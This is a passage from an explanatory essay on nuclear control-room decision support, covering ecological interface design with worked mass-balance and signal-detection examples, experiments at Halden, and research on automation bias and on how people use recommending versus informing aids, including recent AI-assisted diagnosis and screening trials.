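An operator moves up the table to ask why and down it to ask how. Moving up from an open feedwater valve, the operator finds that the valve lets the pumps deliver water, that this water replaces what leaves the steam generator as steam, and that a dry steam generator can't take heat from the core. In the other direction, an operator who has lost the main feedwater pumps can start from the need to remove heat and work down through the means that remain, such as the auxiliary pumps, the valve that connects them, and the room where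 somebody can open that valve by hand.

These links between ends and means distinguish the hierarchy from a parts list. In Vicente and Rasmussen's example of a broken television, a repairer who finds that the power supply has failed can ignore every component that doesn't contribute to it. A diagram that groups components only by location doesn't allow this, because neighbouring components can serve unrelated purposes.

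Vicente and Rasmussen also argue that people naturally think this way. They cite a study in which Itoh and colleagues mapped nuclear operators' problem solving onto an abstraction hierarchy of the plant. This is fairly weak evidence, because the hierarchy has a place for nearly anything an operator might say about a plant. A successful mapping therefore doesn't show that the operator was thinking in terms of it.

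The hierarchy is the main product of the first phase of cognitive work analysis, the method Rasmussen and Vicente developed for studying work before designing tools for it. The remaining phases cover the decisions people make, the strategies they can use, how they divide and coordinate the work, and the skills they need. At each phase, the analyst looks for constraints on what people can do rather than prescribing one correct sequence of actions. For the feedwater system, the analyst would establish that water in and water out must balance, and that an operator could check this by comparing flows or watching a trend, without deciding in advance which check is right.

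### A leak that the level gauge misses

Suppose steam leaves a steam generator at 500 kilograms per second and feedwater enters at the same rate. Then a tube cracks. The primary loop is at a much higher pressure, so its water leaks into the steam generator, at 5 kilograms per second. The mass of water and steam inside, *M*, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = F + L - S$$

where *F* is the feedwater flow, *L* the leak and *S* the steam flow. At first this comes to 500 + 5 − 500, so the steam generator gains 5 kilograms every second. If each kilogram adds 0.06 millimetres to the level, as in the earlier example of shrink, the level starts to climb at 18 millimetres a minute. The controller closes the feedwater valve a little and keeps adjusting until the level is back on target, with feedwater at 495. The sum is now 495 + 5 − 500 = 0, and the level stays where it is for as long as the controller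 can compensate.

Neither flow looks odd by itself, since 495 kilograms per second is an ordinary feedwater flow. A mass-balance display puts the two flows next to the level. With 5 kilograms per second more leaving than entering, the level should be falling by 18 millimetres a minute, but it is steady. Either water is entering by a route the display doesn't show, or one of the readings is wrong. Showing what the controller is doing, for example with a trend of its valve position, would give the operator another clue.

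Vicente and Rasmussen define a fault in these terms, as a break in a relationship that holds when the plant works properly. To see the break, the operator needs every quantity in the relationship. The display also has to cover all the relationships that matter, because nobody knows beforehand which one will break. If a feedwater heater stopped working instead, the flows would still match and only the energy balance would change.

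The operator can't tell from the mismatch where the water is coming from, but can move down the hierarchy to list the possible routes: a cracked tube, or perhaps an auxiliary feedwater valve that hasn't closed fully. Radioactivity in the steam would point to the tube. Moving up the hierarchy, the operator can see why it matters which route it is. A leaking auxiliary valve is a nuisance, but a cracked tube means the steam generator is failing at one of its purposes, keeping radioactive coolant out of the steam.

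The designer's understanding of the plant limits what such a display can show. Real steam generators also continuously drain a little water, called blowdown, to remove impurities. If the blowdown is 5 kilograms per second, a healthy steam generator takes in 505 of feedwater and gives off 500 of steam. When the tube leaks, the controller reduces the feedwater to 500. If the designer forgot about blowdown, the display would show a mismatch on the healthy steam generator and a balance on the leaking one.

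### What a 1 per cent error does

Flow meters are not exact either. A feedwater meter that reads 1 per cent high turns the true 495 into 500, and the leak disappears from the display. The steam meter has errors of its own. If each meter is typically out by 1 per cent, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7 \text{ kilograms per second}$$

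which is larger than the leak.

The computer has to calculate the difference anyway, so it could also monitor it and sound an alarm. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that control theorists have tried to design automatic systems of this kind, which would compare a plant with a mathematical model and analyse the discrepancy, but they chose to show operators the comparison and leave the diagnosis to them. With the errors above, an alarm set at 5 kilograms per second would go off on nearly half of all healthy steam generators, and one set at 14 would catch the leak about one time in ten. An operator looking at the same numbers faces the same statistical limits, but may know that a technician recalibrated one of the meters yesterday. A plant could have both the display and the alarm.

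A good display can make inaccurate meters more useful by showing how the difference changes over time. A meter that always reads slightly high has a roughly constant error at constant power, so an operator who has seen a difference of +3 for weeks would notice a sudden move to −2. A slowly growing leak is harder to detect this way, because meter drift can also change the difference gradually.

Choosing the right mass balance also makes a leak easier to detect. The plant continuously removes a small flow of water from the primary loop, cleans it and returns it. Suppose this flow is 5 kilograms per second, the same as the leak. To make up for the leak, the plant has to return 10 kilograms per second while removing 5. On the steam side, a leak this size is lost among the measurement errors. On the primary side, it is as large as the whole normal flow, so a 1 per cent error hardly matters.

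Some quantities have no sensor. Vicente and Rasmussen suggest calculating these from other readings. They mention work that estimated a corrected water level for a process that at first responds in the wrong direction, as a steam generator does when cold feedwater goes in. Such an estimate would let an operator see the level without this initial fall, called shrink. But if the model behind the estimate is wrong, the operator gets a precise number for something that isn't happening, which is roughly the problem with the valve lamp at Three Mile Island.

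### Designing for events nobody foresaw

The hierarchy determines what to display, and ecological interface design adds rules for how to display it. The word "ecological" comes from a school of psychology that studies people together with their surroundings, in this case the plant. Vicente and Rasmussen, in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, pointed out that the important properties of such a plant are invisible to the unaided eye. Operators can't see a mass balance the way a driver sees the edge of the road, so a display has to show it.

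In 1992, Vicente and Rasmussen divided plant events into three kinds. Operators meet some events often enough to handle them by skill. Others are rare, but designers have foreseen them and provided procedures or automation. The third kind is new to operators and unforeseen by designers, so operators have to improvise. Designers usually choose a control room's instruments by listing possible faults and working out what an operator would need to diagnose each one. Such a list cannot include unforeseen events, but a display of the mass balance would still apply to them.

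Vicente and Rasmussen consider unforeseen events the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. They trace the idea to Risø's early reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, in which people had made errors in unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. Whether an event counts as unforeseen is not always clear. Before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer had warned about the mistake the crew later made, but the crew had no useful preparation for it.

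The design method has three principles, one for each of Rasmussen's levels of behaviour (skill, rule and knowledge):

- Operators should be able to act directly on the display, for instance by dragging a valve's symbol with a mouse. The picture should also build up from small elements to large ones in the same way that practised movements do.
- Each constraint in the plant should correspond to one consistent visual cue. A line joining a bar for water in to a bar for water out could lie flat when the flows match and tilt when they don't.
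- The display should show the whole abstraction hierarchy, so that an operator who has to reason about the plant has a model of it to look at.

In support of the principle about visual cues, Vicente and Rasmussen note that people prefer to act on what they can see and avoid working things out when they can. They cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who set people the same problem of judging size in a visual form and an arithmetical one. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetical answers varied more than ten times as widely as the visual ones, because a slip in the reasoning could produce an error of any size. If the cue on the screen directly shows the physical constraint, an operator who reacts to the tilted line is in effect reacting to the physics.

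The operators at Three Mile Island also followed a simple cue, the water level in the pressuriser, but it stopped indicating how much coolant there was once the water began to boil. Vicente and Rasmussen would have given them a display that showed directly that the coolant had reached boiling conditions. Their example is an overview display by Leo Beltracchi, which plots the plant's heat cycle on a graph of temperature against entropy.

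This preference for the visible also makes an incomplete display dangerous. In several studies they review, people with a diagram, technical experts and novices alike, tended to ignore whatever it left out. In one, people with a deliberately incomplete diagram of a management decision did worse than people with no diagram. Leaving out something like the blowdown could therefore do more harm on a display that operators take for a full picture of the physics than on a row of gauges.

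### From the laboratory to Halden

Vicente's doctoral thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (1991), reported the first test. The test used DURESS, a small simulated process with two reservoirs. One interface showed only the component settings and the values the operator was supposed to control, while the other added the balances and functions from the higher levels of the hierarchy. Novices and people with theoretical expertise watched the process run normally, with a fault, or in ways that broke the laws of physics. They then had to recall the final readings and diagnose the state of the system. According to Vicente and Rasmussen, the results gave the method preliminary support.

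The participants had only one session to learn each interface, so the test could not show what happens once people are used to a display. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a later experiment in which people controlled an interactive version, DURESS II, for six months, using either an ecological interface or a conventional piping diagram. They started the system up, shut it down, and handled routine and unusual faults.

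Lau, Jamieson and colleagues report in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (2008) that many laboratory studies have found benefits from ecological interfaces. But DURESS, a laboratory simulation, is tiny compared with a power plant. Jamieson had obtained broadly similar results with professional operators in a full-scope petrochemical simulator, but the nuclear industry had no comparable results.

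To fill this gap, the researchers ran an experiment at Halden in 2005. Six licensed crews from a boiling water reactor used a full-scope simulator of their own plant. In this type of reactor, water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine, so there are no steam generators. The new displays covered only the secondary side, which includes the turbine and condenser. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, and the results concern only the turbine operators.

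The researchers compared three sets of displays. The traditional set reproduced the plant's original wall panels on screens, as diagrams of pipes and components. The advanced set kept these diagrams and added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings. The ecological set was based on an analysis of the plant's physics. Its condenser display, for example, showed mass and energy flowing in and out, and heat lost next to heat gained. *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain* (Lau, Veland and colleagues, 2008) describes the design work behind this set.

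Each crew handled six scenarios, and procedures could resolve the faults in only three of them. In each scenario, the crew monitored the plant for five to ten minutes, then spent much longer dealing with alarms and the disturbance behind them. Experts had listed in advance what good operators would notice and do, and a process expert awarded up to three points for each item during the run. The operators also rated how difficult the work was.

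The ecological displays had a marked advantage only during the monitoring phase of scenarios that procedures did not cover. Otherwise, the three sets of displays gave similar results. This interaction between display, scenario and phase (*F*(2, 9) = 6.08, *p* = 0.02) accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores.

This advantage before the alarm is encouraging because a crew that sees a problem early has more time, and the Canadian field studies had shown how much of an operator's skill goes into that kind of monitoring. The advanced displays did not produce the same gain, so adding some graphics to the old diagrams was not enough. The theory also predicted an advantage after the alarm, while crews dealt with the unfamiliar fault, but none appeared. Lau and colleagues suggest that some of the operators' effort may by then have gone into carrying out plans they had already made, which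 requires less problem solving. They also mention that the designers had kept the traditional way of operating controls, so the experiment did not really test the principle about acting directly on the display.

The result is based on very few observations. Each crew used the ecological displays in only one scenario that procedures did not cover, so the key average comes from six operators, each observed once for a few minutes. The expert who scored them could presumably see which displays they used.

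A subtler problem is that the researchers adjusted the scores for workload to isolate problem solving. Operators had reported lower workload with both newer sets of displays than with the traditional one, and one item on the workload questionnaire asked about "vague or ambiguous process displays". If a display improves performance partly by making the work easier, the adjustment removes some of the benefit to the plant from the results.

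The same experiment also measured situation awareness. Burns, Jamieson and colleagues (2007), in *Supporting situation awareness through ecological interface design*, found that the ecological displays supported awareness better than traditional ones in events the plant's designers had not planned for, but not where procedures were available. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, used three measures of awareness and found that operators new to the ecological displays did about as well as those using traditional ones. She expected them to improve with training. The two conclusions are compatible if the benefit is limited to unfamiliar events. However, both come from the same six crews as the performance findings, so they do not independently confirm those findings.

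### Is it worth the trouble?

The need for training is the easiest objection to answer. The Halden crews had six hours of training on the new displays and a one-hour refresher, while the traditional displays resembled panels they already knew. In familiar situations, they did about as well with the new displays as with the traditional ones. This suggests that crews can manage the change, although six crews are too few to rule out a small loss in performance. More practice might widen the new displays' advantage, or operators might slowly go back to the few readings they trust.

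The effort of designing these displays is a harder objection to dismiss, because designers have to work out the constraints of every system in the plant and then invent a graphic for each. Upton, Doherty and O'Regan, in *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring*, find the visual principles abstract and sometimes difficult to apply. Dinadis and Vicente (1996), in *Ecological interface design for a power plant feedwater subsystem*, showed that the method can be applied to a realistic part of a nuclear plant, but concluded that it needs to be supplemented with more specific design rules. For example, a designer who knows that the display should show the mass balance still has to choose a scale on which 5 kilograms per second out of 500 is large enough to see.

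Another difficulty is that the benefit disappears where procedures exist. Procedures cover nearly everything a crew does, in training and on shift, so a company could buy the new displays and see no difference for years. Supporters would answer that the displays are for the events procedures don't cover. That is fair, but the case then depends on how often unforeseen events happen and how much the displays help when they do, and testing six crews in a simulator cannot settle either question.

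### What plants have adopted

Control rooms applied part of this idea before the method had a name. After Three Mile Island, plants installed instruments that show how close the coolant is to boiling, which makes one physical constraint visible. But plants added them because an accident had revealed the need for that reading, and Vicente and Rasmussen wanted designers to find such needs without waiting for an accident.

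The full method is more common in research than in plants. In 2008 Lau and colleagues wrote that the nuclear industry had not yet widely adopted it. Lau and Jamieson had suggested in *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor* that a shortage of realistic studies might deter a conservative and heavily regulated industry, just as many plants were modernising their control rooms. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed applications in many fields since 1992 and found that designers use the framework in different ways, so a display labelled "ecological" may not follow all three principles.

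Nuclear researchers are still applying ecological interface design to single systems. Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Design and evaluation of ecological interface for Feedwater Deaerating Tank*, used cognitive work analysis to design displays for equipment that removes dissolved gas from feedwater, and set out to check whether the displays improve operators' situation awareness. A plant that modernised one system at a time would have ecological displays for some systems and pipe diagrams for the rest. The Halden crews worked with the same mixture. Lau and colleagues thought this mixture quite representative of industry practice, but knew of no published research on whether the two kinds of display are compatible.

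## Why can an aid that recommends answers fail its user?

An ecological display can show an operator that feedwater and steam no longer balance, but the operator still has to work out that a tube is leaking. A computer that outputs "tube leak in steam generator B, isolate it" is a recommending aid, which gives the operator a diagnosis or action to accept or reject. An informing aid provides evidence, consequences, reminders or criticism while the operator forms the diagnosis and plan.

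In the mid-1980s, David Woods doubted that an operator using an aid that recommends answers would do at least as well as the aid alone, even if the aid was right more often than the operator. Companies were then starting to sell expert systems, which are programs that reason with rules collected from human specialists.

### A consultant that takes over

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, examined an imaginary expert system. The user starts a session, then looks up and types in the data the program requests. The program outputs a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user accepts or overrides it. Woods noted that developers had built systems on this plan, but left readers to judge how closely the products of the day fitted it.

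The designers of a program that recommends answers concentrate on making those answers usually correct, and leave the user to collect the program's data and carry out its decisions. Woods thought this turned the user into an interface between the machine and the world. The program also controls the session, because it determines which facts matter and in what order. An operator who knows that a technician recalibrated a flow meter yesterday may have nowhere to enter that fact.

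Some developers noticed that users disliked this. Woods quotes a proposal to let physicians enter the facts they considered important, even if the program never used them. The proposal treated physicians' reluctance to use the program as separate from the program's quality. Woods thought such reluctance was very often a symptom of a bad division of work, such as one in which the machine controls the session.

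The user's other job is to filter out wrong answers. Suppose the program lists a tube leak at 0.6, a faulty flow meter at 0.5 and an open auxiliary valve at 0.4. The methods of the time often produced numbers that could only rank the explanations, though they looked like probabilities. Even with true probabilities, the most likely explanation isn't always the one to act on. A crew may want to prepare for a tube leak even if its probability is only one in five, because ignoring a leak would have much worse consequences than ignoring a faulty meter.

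A careful user could solve the whole problem independently and compare answers, but that takes the time the aid was meant to save. It also makes the person duplicate the machine's work, when a person and a machine with different knowledge might catch more errors together.

Woods quotes a complaint from integrated circuit design about a program that connects all but five of the wires. The engineer has to finish the job without knowing why the program put everything else where it did, and so has to rethink the problem from the beginning. A crew that took over a half-finished diagnosis from an aid would have to do the same in less time.

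### Responsibility without usable authority

A licensed operator is free to reject a computer's recommendation. Woods asked whether people can use this freedom in practice when their only options are to accept or reject. If wrongly overriding the computer has serious enough consequences, a user may stop overriding it whatever the evidence. Another user may find reasons to distrust the computer and reject all its recommendations. Woods called this a responsibility-authority double bind, because the user is responsible for the outcome but lacks effective authority over the decision. People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over both responsibility and authority, and the specialist becomes the main problem solver. Authority can also pass to a computer, but the user remains responsible.

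According to *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), an operator looks wrong after an accident if they rejected the aid's correct diagnosis, followed an incorrect one, or rightly suspected the diagnosis but failed to find the real fault.

Their example from a nuclear plant involves written procedures rather than a computer. After the Three Mile Island accident, the managers of one plant required workers to follow every procedure to the letter. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Larry Hirschhorn, who studied the plant, found that workers could be blamed both for departing from a bad procedure and for following it. Getting a procedure changed was slow. The workers therefore developed a covert way of working, which one described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

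Woods and colleagues call the research on splitting authority from responsibility limited but consistent. The plant example suggests that management creates much of the operators' dilemma, so it could also ease it, for instance by promising not to punish operators who override an aid for a stated reason. This would restore some of their authority, but they would still need a way to tell when the aid is wrong.

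### Technicians working with an expert system

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment. The system requested observations and tests, and the technicians carried them out and reported the results. Some technicians did what each request specified and waited for the next. Others formed their own idea of where the diagnosis was going and judged whether each request made sense.

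The work repeatedly departed from the course the system's designers had expected. A request might not specify everything the technician needed to know, a technician might carry out a test wrongly, or the equipment might be in a condition the rules did not cover. The active technicians were better at noticing and correcting these departures, while the passive ones were more likely to continue with an unproductive session. Good results therefore depended on knowledge that the system was supposed to have made unnecessary.

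The study is good evidence of how the arrangement fails, but weaker evidence that being active helps, since the active technicians may have been better at the job. It also did not test technicians with an informing aid on the same faults.

Woods and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that supports the point about understanding. In 1984 Smith and Goodman had people assemble an electrical circuit from written instructions. Those who received only a list of steps made more errors than those whose instructions also explained how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function.

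Nuclear operators working from paper procedures, in simulators and in real events, made two kinds of error. Some kept following the steps when the situation had changed and required something else. Others saw that the standard response would not work but missed something, such as a side effect, when they adapted it. Stricter instructions to follow the procedure would make the first error more common, and more freedom to adapt it would make the second more common. An aid that pointed out side effects would help operators avoid the second error without taking away that freedom.

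### Advice that helps someone think

Woods looked at studies of people advising people to find out what good advice looks like. Alty and Coombs had observed a university's computer advisers in 1980. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for certain facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, with little explanation of how they had reached it. The solution usually worked, but often for a problem that was only close to the user's real one. In the better sessions, adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

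Woods concluded that a good adviser has to be able to answer questions about a plan, such as what must be true before a step will work, whether it has side effects, how it interacts with the crew's other actions, and what they will have to deal with afterwards. Suppose a crew suspects a tube leak and plans to isolate steam generator B. Even without a diagnosis of its own, an informing aid could remind them to check that the other steam generators can carry the heat. It could also warn that water will keep leaking into the isolated steam generator until they lower the pressure in the primary loop, and that the generator's relief valve may open and release radioactive steam if they wait too long.

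Woods saw two ways to build such tools. One is to display the problem graphically, as ecological interface design does. The other is a critiquing system, in which the person proposes a plan and the program comments on it. Perry Miller described an early example, ATTENDING, in 1983. It critiqued a physician's plan for managing a patient.

Critiquing has since been tested with hospital laboratory technologists. In 1999 Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and their colleagues reported a study in which technologists had to identify antibodies in blood samples despite many misleading clues. A program tracked the conclusions they marked on screen and commented on steps that looked like mistakes. Technologists who received the comments made fewer wrong identifications than those who used the same software without them, including on a case that the program's knowledge did not properly cover. An aid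 that simply output an answer would have been most dangerous on that case.

In the laboratory, the technologists did their reasoning on the screen, so the program could follow it. Control room operators talk to each other and move valves, and a program that had to infer their plan from the valves might object too late. A critic also has to be right most of the time, or operators will learn to dismiss its comments, as they do with alarms that keep sounding for no reason.

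Recommendations have a particular drawback when people are fixated on a wrong diagnosis. Woods asked whether a machine's answer would make people consider more alternatives or fewer. In flight-planning experiments published in 1994, Charles Layton, Smith and Elaine McCoy found that it could make them consider fewer. When the computer proposed a poor route, people who saw the proposal were more likely to choose that route than people who had only a tool for sketching and testing their own routes.

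The two kinds of aid overlap. A comment that a reading "doesn't fit a tube leak" implies that the diagnosis is wrong, and an aid that recommends answers can also list all its evidence. The order matters more than the wording, because an operator who has already formed a view can compare it with the machine's. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, later argued more generally that people must be able to see what automation is doing and redirect it easily. An operator who can only accept or reject a recommendation has very little ability to redirect the automation.

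### An alarm as evidence

Even a simple alarm recommends a kind of answer, that something is wrong. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models an automatic monitor and a person who checks the plant when the monitor sounds an alarm. The model uses signal detection theory, which describes how a person or device separates a signal from noise.

Suppose the monitor combines its readings into one number that tends to be higher when there is a fault. The values for a healthy plant and a faulty one overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. A low threshold catches more faults and also sounds more false alarms. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages measured in units of their spread. If *H* is the share of faults that set off the alarm, and *F* the share of healthy checks that do, then

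$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For a monitor with 95 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms, *d′* is 1.64 + 1.64, or about 3.3. Moving the threshold changes *H* and *F* together and leaves *d′* the same. If the designer lowers it until false alarms reach 20 per cent, hits rise to 99.3 per cent.

Suppose the monitor makes 1,000 checks, and 20 of them involve a fault. At the stricter setting it detects 19 of the faults but also sounds 49 false alarms, or 5 per cent of the 980 healthy checks. Only 19 of its 68 alarms (28 per cent) are right, although the monitor is very good. At the looser setting it sounds about 216 alarms, of which 9 per cent are right.

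The operator then checks each alarm. Assume that this check uses independent information, confirms 90 per cent of real faults and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false alarms. The results in these illustrative cases are:

| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 68 | 216 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 28% | 9% |
| Share still right among those the operator confirms | 78% | 48% |
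| Faults missed by the monitor alone | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Faults missed after the operator's check | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The check makes a confirmed alarm much more trustworthy. At the stricter setting, the operator confirms 17.1 real faults and only 4.9 false alarms. But the operator also dismisses 1.9 real faults, so the expected number missed rises from 1.0 to 2.9. Because a filter can only remove alarms, the operator can't catch a fault that never set one off without also monitoring independently.

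About 4 per cent of the dismissed alarms are real, twice the rate for the plant as a whole. An operator who treats an alarm as a recommendation to accept or reject has no reason to return to it after dismissing it, but one who treats it as evidence has reason to look again in ten minutes. Woods drew the same conclusion from the model and compared the machine's output to testimony.

In the table, the pair misses 2.1 faults with the looser threshold instead of 2.9, assuming that operators check 216 alarms as carefully as 68. If the extra work lowers their hit rate from 90 per cent to below 86 per cent, the pair misses more faults with the looser threshold than with the stricter one. Sorkin and Woods found that designers usually choose the threshold that is best for the monitor alone, which is not the best for monitor and operator together. The best setting for the pair depends on the operator's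 workload and way of monitoring.

Experiments show some of these effects, though the benefits of an aid can outweigh them. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots do a tracking task that resembled flying while they watched for other aircraft on a collision course. An alert assisted them but was wrong a quarter of the time. When it gave four false alarms for every miss, the pilots became less willing to act on it, but their accuracy and tracking were better than with an alert that gave equal numbers of each. If an alert seldom misses anything, people can leave the display alone while the alert is silent.

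More than half the aircraft in that experiment were on a collision course, so even the alert with many false alarms was right 42 times out of 58. In a plant, where faults are rare, alarms set to the same threshold would mostly be false.

Operators might use their attention better if an aid showed how likely a fault is instead of giving a plain alarm. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz found that such displays can help people divide attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load. But Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle level to their alert. In their first experiment, the middle level made pilots faster when tracking was easy but slower when it was hard. Operators may therefore not have time to use more finely graded evidence when it would be most useful.

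### When both rely on the same sensor

The operator's check was valuable because it was independent. One way to see this is to work with odds. With 20 faults in 1,000 checks, the odds of a fault are 20 to 980. An alarm is 19 times as likely from a faulty plant as from a healthy one (95 per cent against 5), and the operator's confirmation is 9 times as likely (90 against 10). If the two are independent, the odds after both are

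$$\frac{20}{980} \times 19 \times 9 \approx 3.5$$

or 3.5 to 1, which is the 78 per cent in the table. If the operator sees only the data that produced the alarm, and interprets it the same way, the confirmation is certain as soon as the alarm sounds. The factor of 9 becomes 1, and the chance of a fault stays at 28 per cent however confident the operator feels.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose a drifting sensor causes 30 of the 49 false alarms, and the operator checks them against the same sensor and so confirms all 30. If the operator handles the other alarms as before, about 32 false alarms and 17 real ones are confirmed, so a confirmed alarm is right only 35 per cent of the time.

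Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, studied people who monitored a system alongside an automatic alarm. The person and the alarm used independent, partly overlapping or identical information. The more their information overlapped, the worse the pair was at telling normal from abnormal states. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large, which the researchers thought was probably the more realistic condition.

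Operators who have the same readings as an aid can still contribute to the diagnosis, because they may know about yesterday's maintenance or reason differently. But an aid that collects and processes every relevant reading and shows only its conclusion removes most of their chances to contribute. The operator needs access to at least one piece of evidence that the aid did not use, such as radioactivity in the steam if the aid based its diagnosis only on flows and levels.

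### If the aid is nearly always right

Suppose an aid is right in 990 cases out of 1,000. Operators review its answers, correct half of its 10 errors and wrongly reject 2 per cent of its right answers. They gain 5 correct answers and lose about 20, so the operators and the aid together are right in about 975 cases, fewer than the 990 they would have got right if the operators had accepted every answer.

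This is the strongest argument against keeping a person in the decision, and the arithmetic holds for any accurate aid. If the aid is right with probability *p*, and operators correct a share *c* of its errors and reject a share *r* of its right answers, their review helps only when

$$r < c\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With *p* at 0.99 and *c* at one half, operators improve on the aid only if they reject fewer than about 1 in 200 of its right answers, and few people are that restrained. If the aid is right only 90 per cent of the time, the same operators raise the total from 900 to 932. Reviewing an aid's answers therefore helps less as the aid improves, unless people get better at recognising its remaining errors.

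Experiments support this. According to Wickens and Colcombe, when a diagnostic aid is more reliable than its user, the user usually does better with the aid than without it, but worse than by always following it. People may also depend on an aid too much, continuing to use it when its reliability falls below about 75 per cent even though they would do better to ignore it.

The objection also applies to an informing aid, since an operator can reach the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Woods accepted that full automation is sometimes right, for example where the environment is too dangerous for people. The fast reactor trip is another good case for full automation.

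For slower and rarer faults, it matters which 990 answers were correct. With 20 faults in 1,000 checks, a program that never reports a fault is right 980 times. An aid that is right on all 980 healthy checks and half the faults is right 990 times. If operators review this aid at the rates above, they still reduce the number of correct answers to 975. But they increase the number of faults found from 10 to nearly 15, while raising about 20 false concerns. If missing a fault is more than about four times as bad as a false concern, the operators and aid together do better than the aid alone. A false concern can still do harm, because shutting off the injection in response could damage a core.

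The 99 per cent is also difficult to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that an aid is wrong no more than 1 per cent of the time on a certain kind of fault, a company needs 299 independent cases of that fault without an error. No plant will have 299 real tube ruptures, so the cases would come from a simulator, which would test the aid only on faults that somebody thought to simulate. The objection is therefore strong for well-understood faults with plenty of data, and much weaker for a combination of faults nobody has tried.

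Operators can't count on correcting a fixed share of an aid's errors either. Its errors on an unfamiliar fault may come from the same misleading readings that confuse the crew, so assuming that the crew will correct half of them could be far too generous.

### What people do with imperfect advice

Automation bias is the usual name for following a machine too readily. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to take a wrong action because the machine prompted it.

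In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how students on a simulated flight task responded when an automatic aid missed an event or prompted a wrong action. Some students had the aid, which monitored the gauges, and others had only the gauges, which were always accurate. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the same events among students without it. When the aid prompted an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two times in three.

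Mosier and her colleagues had also tested professional airline pilots, who normally have more to lose by trusting a machine than students in a laboratory do. In a simulator, pilots too could respond to a false engine-fire message by shutting down a healthy engine. Some pilots later remembered supporting signs of a fire that had not been there, so asking people afterwards whether they checked the evidence is a poor way to find out whether they did.

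People also ignore advice that would have helped them. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes this as the usual response to aids that are sometimes wrong. This finding conflicts with the evidence of over-reliance less than it seems to, because someone with a heavy workload may skip a check when no alarm has sounded, then dismiss the next alarm because the last five were false. Telling people to trust the aid more, or less, across the board would make one of these errors worse. They need to know when to trust it, which requires some idea of how it fails.

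Modern AI has not removed the problem. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed written cases with advice from a large language model. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These physicians scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others, although both groups were free to ignore the advice. A good model makes errors in far fewer than half of cases, so the trial shows how much harm an error can do when it occurs, but not whether the physicians would gain or lose from the model overall.

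In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Decision tasks tended to produce losses, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

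That pattern fits the arithmetic of the 990 correct answers. Most of those experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's, and as systems get stronger, human review lowers the average on more tasks. But the comparison is harsh on the combination, because it uses whichever of the human or the AI turned out to do better alone. A crew facing an unfamiliar fault doesn't know beforehand whether its own judgement or the machine's will be better.

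Breast cancer screening, which like plant monitoring looks for rare problems, provides a more encouraging recent case. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening with AI support. The AI program gave each image a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists made the decisions. In 2025 Veronica Hernström and her colleagues reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with AI. In the final results in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings in the AI group, against 1.76 in the standard group. This met the trial's criterion for AI-supported screening being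 no worse than standard screening, but did not establish a reduction.

The program supplied evidence and directed the radiologists' attention but left the diagnosis to them, much as Woods proposed. The trial can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores or the second reader, so it doesn't prove that informing users works better than recommending answers. Unlike designers of reactor aids, designers of screening aids can also learn from thousands of confirmed cancers and from follow-up that eventually reveals most of the cancers everyone missed.

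## Which support tools have been tested with operators, and do AI tools pass the same tests?

There are few reactor crews and serious faults are rare, so researchers test control room tools by putting a handful of crews through simulated faults. They have tested alarm systems and computerised procedures this way. In much of the published work on programs that diagnose faults, and on newer tools built on language models, researchers tested the software without operators.

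Four kinds of tool leave different decisions to the operator:

| Kind of tool | What it takes in | What it shows | What the operator still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm processing | Alarm signals and the state of equipment | A shorter or sorted set of alarms | What the alarms mean and what to do |
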